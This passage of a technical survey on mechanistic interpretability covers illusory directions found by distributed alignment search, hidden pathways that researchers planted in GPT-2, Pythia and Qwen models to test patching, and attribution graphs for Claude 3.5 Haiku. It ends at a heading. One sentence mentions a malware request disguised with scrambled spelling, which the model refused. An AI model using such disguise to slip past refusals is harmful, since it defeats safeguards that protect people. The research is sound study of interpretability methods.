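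They expect illusory directions to be common in MLP layers, even in layers that play no part in the task. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions. Its output matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and activity in those dimensions never reaches the stream. When an earlier component sends a signal to a later one through the stream, an MLP layer between them usually picks up a trace of it. Some of this trace falls in the null space, which supplies the disconnected direction. The layer can also write almost any vector to the stream, including the signal itself, which supplies the dormant direction.

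### An illusory direction in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit has this arrangement, because MLP layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that read their position signal. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on that layer's neurons and another on the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name. The figures come from the paper's conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). A loss above 100% means the patch reversed the average preference.

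| Patched | Logit difference lost | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing the null-space part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, even though that part can't affect the output by itself. By contrast, removing the part of the residual-stream direction that the name movers ignore made little difference. Further checks showed that the S-inhibition heads write to this direction, as the known circuit predicts.

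Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is their most persuasive evidence, because a layer with random weights can't have learned anything about the task, so the effect depends on where the layer sits in the network.

The same thing happened with factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For 40 pairs of facts, they trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching it changed the model's answer, for example from the Eiffel Tower's city to the Colosseum's. Patching the whole layer, or the direction without its null-space part, had little effect. They proved that for every such patch there is a ROME-style weight edit with the same effect on the layer's output at the patched token. This may explain Hase and colleagues' finding that edits succeed in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact, since an edit can activate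 a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored it.

### The reply and what remained in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept Makelov et al.'s algebra but reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as part of how the network represents information, and think a good method should be able to find them. Ordinary activations vary partly within the null space of later weights, so a good direction may have a part there too.

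They support this with the toy network. Neuron 3 is the correct direction, but it isn't at right angles to the null space, because neurons 2 and 3 can offset each other in the output. Removing its null-space part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector moves the output from 1 only to 1.8, instead of to 5, so Makelov and colleagues' test would reject the correct direction.

This example depends on the length of the vector. The same calculation keeps 20% of the effect for neuron 3 and 40% for the illusory direction, so the test scores the wrong direction higher. Wu and colleagues add that the original code rescales the remaining part to length 1, which they believe makes the loss larger, but rescaling restores the full output of 5 for both directions. The toy network has only one output, so removing the null space from either direction leaves the same line, and the test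 gives both the same result. This is a weakness of the toy example, but GPT-2's MLP layers write to 768 dimensions, where different directions can leave different remainders.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from language models. They regard reversing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure, and point out that the logit measure can exaggerate effects. Lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as losing about half of the logit difference, though the model's answer would stay the same. That warning is fair, but the average logit difference here was about 3.3, so losing 46.7% of it is a substantial change.

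Their own replication also weakens the argument from low accuracy, because in this circuit a component can score near zero on its own and still belong to the mechanism. They obtained similar figures for layer 8, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They then trained a direction in each of the layer's attention heads, and every head scored 0%. Heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads, scored below 20% even together.

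The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way only has to produce the other prompt's answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts. The conference version says the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Overfitting doesn't explain the IOI result, which the researchers measured on separate test prompts.

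Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both the reply and the conference version. The remaining disagreement is partly about what a patch is meant to show. A dormant pathway is a legitimate discovery if the claim is only that changing a direction can control the output. But the experiment with random weights is good evidence that a successful patch isn't enough to show that the model uses the direction to produce its normal answers. Makelov and colleagues found directions that work through dormant pathways on two tasks and argued informally that they should be widespread, but nobody had measured how common they are.

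### Why a learned direction can outdo the whole component

It may seem odd that part of an activation can have a larger effect than all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations and $w$ the gradient of the output. If the output responds roughly linearly, patching along a direction $d_i$ of length 1 changes it by $(w^\top d_i)(d_i^\top \Delta)$. Over a full set of directions at right angles, these effects add up to the effect of patching everything:

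$$\sum_i (w^\top d_i)(d_i^\top \Delta) = w^\top \Delta$$

One direction can therefore beat the whole only if the others push the output back. For a single pair of prompts, the direction with the largest effect lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, and its effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|w\|\,\|\Delta\| + w^\top \Delta\right)$$

This effect can be large even when $w^\top \Delta$ is zero and patching the whole component does nothing. For neurons 1 and 2 of the toy network, $w$ is (0, 2) and $\Delta$ is (4, 0), which gives an effect of 4, the jump from 1 to 5 in the table.

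DAS tends to find such directions because its usual objective keeps rewarding larger effects. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, its score is typically two to three times that of patching the whole state. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one direction in the final state moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input rather than exceed it, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models.

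When patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole component, that doesn't prove the direction uses a dormant pathway. In the IOI experiment, patching the residual-stream direction reversed 74.8% of answers, compared with 54.8% for the whole stream, and Makelov and colleagues consider that direction faithful. But a larger effect isn't evidence that DAS has isolated the variable more cleanly.

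### Activations the model never produces

A dormant direction doesn't vary on ordinary inputs, so patching along it creates an activation the model wouldn't produce by itself. The noise used in causal tracing raised the same concern. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that most interventions create such activations to some extent.

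Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates eventually leaves the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three methods moved language models' activations measurably away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites them as sums of learned features), and Boundless DAS.

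This divergence is harmless if it lies entirely in the null space of everything downstream, because it then can't affect the output. They call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway. In one of their examples, a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input's activation makes the network classify it as A, as a researcher would hope. But for one of the two B inputs, this works only through a unit that stays at zero for every natural A and B. Moving the patched activation back among the natural A activations switches that unit off, and the network no longer classifies the input as A.

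Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made, as in the earlier dispute. A patch can also look harmless on the tested prompts but change the model's behaviour in another context. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty to DAS that pulls patched activations towards natural ones with the same values of the variables. In a 7-billion-parameter model, small penalties reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. But the penalty treats all divergence alike, and they had no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

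### Pathways planted in real models

In an ordinary model, researchers can't check whether a successful patch used the normal mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this possible by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(u^\top x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP layer, $u$ is a chosen direction and the threshold $b$ is higher than $u^\top x$ on any benchmark prompt. The units therefore output zero on all these prompts and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. An intervention can still push $u^\top x$ over the threshold. If a successful patch fails once the planted units are off, it succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

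The main tasks were subject–verb agreement and gendered pronouns ("The king from Paris said that *he*"). Three types of pathway make some individual neurons behave abnormally. One activates new units, another drives a single existing neuron beyond its usual range, and the third does the same to 64 existing neurons. The fourth type is harder to detect because it spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its usual range, so only their combination is unusual.

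Distance from natural activations did not identify which patches had used a planted pathway. On the gender task, two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 (0.5 is chance) among successful patches, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. Successful patches that used the planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than those that used the normal mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the normal mechanism may need a larger change.

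They also trained DAS on the altered models. The table shows the share of DAS's successes in which planted pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin, for the three types that affect individual neurons.

| Model | Gender | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

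On the gender task, DAS nearly always used the planted pathway, except with the fourth type, where the share was only 6–25%. It used the planted pathway much less often on agreement, where the natural signal is strong, though the share was higher in the larger models. Liu and Chen designed the pathways to have a strong effect once active, so these figures show what DAS does when an easy shortcut exists, not how often real models contain one. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the planted share on the gender task from nearly all to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded on 87–89% of prompts.

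All of these patches were in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as a safer place for DAS than inside an MLP layer. Patching there may still be safer, but it doesn't protect against hidden pathways downstream.

Liu and Chen built a detector to look for hidden pathways without planting any. It reruns a patched model while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision margin disappears. For the three types of pathway that affect individual neurons, the detector separated successes that used the wrong mechanism from genuine ones with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00.

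In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard patching and DAS lost more than a typical natural margin under this test. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average was zero on every task. Liu and Chen then made DAS avoid the direction it would normally choose and the site's main directions of variation. This restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks in Pythia-6.9B with only one main direction excluded, and the detector flagged none of them. The real signal probably extends over many directions, as Wu and colleagues' view would suggest.

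Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On subject–verb agreement, the detector flagged 49 of 154 restricted successes with one main direction excluded and 47 of 155 with four excluded, about 30% in each case. With 32 excluded, it flagged only 2 of 55. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because there is no way to confirm, in an unmodified model, that the wrong mechanism produced them. Holding neurons within range can also exaggerate the loss if later layers react to the change.

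The low rates elsewhere don't rule out hidden pathways either. In the altered models, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unusual. A version that also compares combinations of neurons with natural ones did better on the Pythia models, but was no better than chance on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B. In the two largest models, Liu and Chen checked only every other layer after the patch. The detector also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention, such as the dormant pathway in the IOI circuit, which changes where the name movers attend.

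## Circuits of learned features and attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A researcher using distributed alignment search must first guess which variable to look for. Researchers can instead learn a large set of directions, called features, before choosing a task, and then build circuits out of them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used learned features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, arrived at individual answers. These circuits are much easier to read than circuits of heads and MLP layers. But they describe a substitute network trained to imitate the model, and the substitute can produce the same outputs as the model while computing them differently.

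### Why heads and layers may be the wrong units

A component is polysemantic if it serves several unrelated functions. An MLP layer processes every token of every text, so knowing that layer 8 matters for a task doesn't show which of its functions the task uses. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for working with units smaller than heads and layers. Single neurons are smaller, but often polysemantic too.

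One likely cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a two-dimensional space holds three features, with directions 120° apart:

$$(1,\ 0), \qquad \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the projections on the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative values into 0, which leaves only the first feature, at its correct strength. If the first two features are both active with a strength of 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half their strength. If all three are active with a strength of 1, the vectors cancel out. The arrangement works only when few features are active at once, which is plausible for text, since one sentence involves few of the concepts a model represents.

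Distributed alignment search rotates the axes of the space, but no rotation of a two-dimensional space can give each of three features its own axis. If superposition is common, a researcher needs more directions than the space has dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a set of directions and lets only a few be active at a time. It rewrites an activation $x$ as

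$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x) \geq 0$ is its strength, $b$ is a constant vector and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the features miss. A simple encoder computes the strengths, for example $f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i^\top x + c_i)$. Training minimises

$$\|\epsilon(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but increases the error. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

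SAE features describe what an activation contains, but they are awkward for tracing how one layer's features produce the next layer's. The path runs through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the effect of one feature depends on which others are active. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP layer itself. It reads the layer's input and predicts its output:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

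Here $d_i$ is the vector that feature $i$ writes to the residual stream. Each feature reads from and writes to the stream without passing through the original neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found that transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs in models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) added a linear path that bypasses the features, which made the features more interpretable for the same loss of model performance.

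### Sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs to study subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. One pair of prompts was "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees", which call for "has" and "have". The researchers treated every feature and every error term as a node in the model's graph. Because the features and the error add up to the original activation, splitting it this way leaves the model's output unchanged until someone patches a node.

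They used integrated gradients to estimate the noising effect of each node, based on the change in strength for a feature and the change in the whole vector for an error term. They kept the nodes with large enough estimated effects, positive or negative, then selected edges in a similar way.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that explain most of the performance | 100 | 500 |
| Neurons that explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
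| Nodes in the circuit they interpreted | 86 | 223 |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The comparison with neurons makes the features look better than they should, because one error node can carry as much information as a whole activation vector. In the first version of the paper, Marks and colleagues (2024) reported that the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in Pythia's activations. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the circuits' performance, while removing those of attention and MLP layers did less damage. The faithfulness scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, where features respond to particular words that may not appear in the test prompts.

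The last two rows of the table cover only agreement across a relative clause, while the first two average over four sentence types. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also notes that the interpreted circuits have low faithfulness. Their structure is readable: some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some detect the end of the clause, and some promote the matching verb form. But with a faithfulness of 0.21, most of the model's performance depends on nodes that the researchers did not interpret.

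Marks and colleagues also used feature circuits to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier. They trained classifiers on top of both models to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They traced each classifier's circuit, inspected its features by hand, and zeroed the ones that seemed irrelevant to the profession, which were 55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma. They then retrained the last layer on the same biased data.

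The table shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's profession and gender on a balanced test set. For gender, 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession, Pythia | Gender, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Chosen features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
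| Chosen features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

Removing neurons worked much less well, even when the researchers used the balanced data to pick the ones most responsible for gender. The neurons that carried gender also carried profession, as expected of polysemantic units. The experiment is good evidence that people can tell what many features represent. It provides little evidence about the circuit's edges, because researchers can delete features without knowing how they connect.

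### How Anthropic builds an attribution graph

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, and doesn't need a corrupted prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which imitates all of a model's MLP layers together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and $a^\ell$ lists the strengths of the features that read there, then

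$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training brings $\hat{y}^\ell$ close to the true MLP output $y^\ell$ at every layer while penalising active features. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active per token.

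Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to several layers, which makes the graphs shorter. Models often amplify the same information layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders need a new feature at each layer to represent this. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The CLT merged these into features in the first layer.

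Replacing the MLP layers with the CLT gives a replacement model. For each prompt, the researchers turn this into a local replacement model with two changes. First, they freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at their values from the original run. Each head is then linear, because it moves a fixed share of each vector through fixed matrices. Second, they add an error node at every layer and position to supply the difference $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$. If one coordinate of an MLP output is 2.0 and the CLT predicts 1.7, the error node adds 0.3.

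The local replacement model now matches every activation and output of the original on that prompt. This is true by construction, however poor the CLT is, so it isn't evidence that the CLT is right.

The only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation threshold. The edge from a source $s$ to a feature $t$ is therefore

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear path from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, both directly through the residual stream and through the frozen heads. Suppose one source has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5, a second has a strength of 1 and a weight of −0.3, and an error node contributes 0.4. The edges are 1.0, −0.3 and 0.4, and the target's input is exactly their sum, 1.1. If its threshold is 0.8, the feature is active with a strength of 1.1.

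Attribution patching estimates effects in the original model, often inaccurately. The edges of an attribution graph are exact effects in the replacement model, so their accuracy for the original model depends on how closely the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and the frozen parts approximate it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers score each node by its influence on the output across all paths and keep those responsible for about 80% of the total influence, which cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold. They then sort the remaining features into labelled groups by hand.

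### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

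In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and capital features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

To check the graph, the researchers changed feature groups in the original model. They inhibited a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strengths.

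| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

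In the last test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. This is the strongest result, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce that answer. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger injection.

The method guarantees some of the other results. To avoid counting a feature's effect twice, the researchers compute the changed MLP outputs once and hold them fixed up to a chosen layer. Any direct effect on a feature that reads its input within those layers must then agree with the graph. As Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge, only later effects can contradict it, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answer. Those changes are real evidence for the graph, but the weakening of the "Texas" feature when they inhibit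 "Dallas" may add little.

The interventions are also large. Inhibition can make a feature's strength negative, which never happens in an ordinary run, so it risks activating a pathway that is normally inactive. Ameisen and colleagues say they often need such large changes, probably because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They usually try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. However, Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

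Other case studies tested more specific predictions. Haiku completed a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the graph contained "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break before the second line, which suggests the model had planned the rhyme. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the predicted last word only when done at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

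For 36 + 59, the graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the size of the answer but added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Both results fit the separation between last digit and size, but the predicted last digit was correct in only one of the two tests.

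### How closely the replacement matches the model

Many of the quantitative tests used a small 18-layer research model instead of Haiku.

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same next token with all MLP layers replaced and no error nodes | 18-layer model | 50% of prompts |
| Average error in reproducing MLP outputs | 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Average error in reproducing MLP outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
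| Prompts whose graphs gave satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about a quarter |

The 50% figure comes from prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on easier text is probably higher. The last figure is an informal estimate by Lindsey and colleagues, who describe their published examples as success cases.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much of a graph's influence comes from features and how much from error nodes. In one example from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, compared with 37% when they used per-layer transcoders. The rest began at error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation.

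To compare the graphs with the original model, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded the effects on later features. The rank correlation between the graphs' predictions and the measured effects was 0.72. Some of this agreement may be built into the test, since they held the changed MLP outputs fixed over three layers.

A broader test applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The responses diverged quickly over further layers, especially in size. This could be partly because the frozen scaling factors no longer adjust. The graphs therefore predict nearby effects fairly well and distant ones poorly, which is a problem for explanations with many steps.

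### Matching outputs with a different computation

A transcoder could reproduce an MLP layer's outputs perfectly on its training data while computing them differently, and a graph built from it would then describe steps the model never takes. Ameisen and colleagues want the transcoder to compute the outputs the same way the layer does, a property they call mechanistic faithfulness. This differs from the faithfulness score used for circuits, which compares only outputs.

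Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, describes a case where a transcoder gets the mechanism wrong. The original network computes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers this solution. But when 5% of the training inputs are the same point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$, the transcoder also learns a feature that detects $p$ and outputs $p$, even though the original network has no special mechanism for $p$. The sparsity penalty favours this memorised solution because it needs only one active feature for $p$, while the faithful solution needs three.

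The difference appears near $p$. Suppose the memorised feature has strength $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes that amount to each of the first three outputs. At $p$ its strength is 1, and all three outputs are right. If $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the network's outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, but the feature's strength also falls to 0.9, so it writes 0.9 to all three. With this feature, each output depends on inputs that should not affect it.

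Olah's proposed remedy follows from this. The Jacobian is the table of how fast each output changes with each input, and training can penalise the difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder might learn to game the penalty. Matching the Jacobian exactly might not be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds many small, meaningless entries to it.

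Olah also gives a reason to think the problem has limits. A transcoder has to reproduce the output of each MLP layer, not just the final answer, which leaves it little room to differ from the model, just as two sorting programs that must agree after every step have little room to differ. This argument is weaker for a CLT, because its early features can write directly to late layers and skip the steps between. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed such a case in the Copenhagen example, where per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other in turn but the CLT graph did not.

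*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the usual training penalties encourage this kind of skipping. Its toy network computes $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$ in two layers, the first computing the two XORs and the second combining them. The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer feature. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and output the final answer directly. Such a lookup table is unusually easy to learn here because there are only 16 possible inputs.

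The incentive arises because Anthropic's penalty for a feature depends on the length of the single vector formed by stacking all the vectors the feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a stacked length of $\sqrt{9} = 3$, whereas nine separate features that each write one of those vectors have lengths that add up to 9. The penalty therefore rises less when an active feature also writes to a later layer than when a new feature activates in that layer.

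The paper also reports preliminary evidence from language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes produced sharply different graphs for the same behaviour. When Gemma-2-2B continued a standard software licence, the per-layer graph contained general grammatical features alongside some memorised ones, while the cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit, so either graph could be wrong.

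This bias doesn't undermine the main finding about Dallas. It removes intermediate steps from the graph, so it can't easily explain why the graph has a "Texas" step, and the Sacramento result came from the original model. The direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful, because leaving out an intermediate step would produce a path like that.

Larger CLTs reproduced the 18-layer model's activations and answers better, but in Anthropic's own perturbation tests, the direction of their responses matched the model's slightly less well. This is another warning sign, because it shows that a CLT can imitate a model's outputs better without matching its mechanism more closely.

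Researchers often judge replacement models by their outputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time, and concludes that poor decomposition can't explain why certain circuits are missing at that size. This agreement shows that the replacement can do the task, but it could still use a different mechanism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets a stricter goal, that perturbing the replacement should have the same effect as perturbing the original. It trains corrections to match both the MLP outputs and the model's final probabilities, though neither target directly rewards using the same mechanism.

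### What the graphs leave out

The graphs show what information attention heads move, but not why the heads attend where they do. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", induction heads predict "Sally". Haiku's graph contains only an edge from the first "Sally" to that prediction and omits the matching "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues admit that older methods explain this better, and that their graphs are "essentially useless" in many cases where attention is central to the computation. The IOI circuit would probably be one of these cases, since most of its heads control where the name movers attend. Some researchers have begun to learn features for attention layers as well.

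Graphs also omit inactive features, although suppression can be important. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar people and topics switch them off. When the model answers a question, these suppressed features help explain why, but they don't appear in the graph. Unusual text can also make a graph hard to interpret. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led the model to refuse.

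The features may be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Larger CLTs tended to have narrower features. Grouping features by hand makes the graph readable but relies on the researcher's judgement, and different prompts may activate different members of a group.

### Attribution graphs in other models

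Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library that builds attribution graphs for popular open models. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups then published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, which hosts an interactive viewer for the graphs. Researchers who used neurons instead of transcoder features found a very similar route from city to state to capital in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

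*ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling: it clusters the parts of a graph by what activates them and what they affect, then has a language model write the descriptions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. With transcoders replacing all 32 MLP layers and no error correction, the generator produced qualitatively the same images on 512 prompts. The paper concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis, but similar images don't show that the mechanism is the same.

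The compute needed to train CLTs has limited their use on large models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one on a single H100 GPU would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and about 3,844 for the 9-billion-parameter version. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers a library for training CLTs at larger scale. Single-layer transcoders take less compute, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* includes some for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only eight of its expert sub-networks.

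## Circuits of individual MLP neurons

Unlike learned features, a model's own neurons need no trained substitute and leave no error nodes. Researchers had mostly stopped using neurons as units because many are polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that this was premature, at least for circuits. On a standard grammar benchmark, their circuits of MLP neurons were about as small and as faithful as circuits of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. This result does not settle whether each neuron in such a circuit has one meaning, which researchers were still debating in November 2026.

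### Activations and outputs

An MLP layer first computes a long vector of hidden activations $h$, with one number per neuron. It then multiplies $h$ by a matrix to get the output $m$, which it adds to the residual stream. In Llama models the two steps are

$$h = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x, \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

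The nonlinearity acts on each coordinate of $h$ separately. For example, if two neurons in a ReLU layer receive 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45° first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Applying the nonlinearity after a rotation therefore changes what the layer computes, so the original axes aren't interchangeable with others. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

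The output $m$, like the residual stream it joins, has no privileged basis. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of its 4,096 coordinates mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier studies used these coordinates as the "neurons" they compared with learned features. This probably explains part of the large advantage that Marks and colleagues found for features.

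### Subject–verb agreement with 200 neurons

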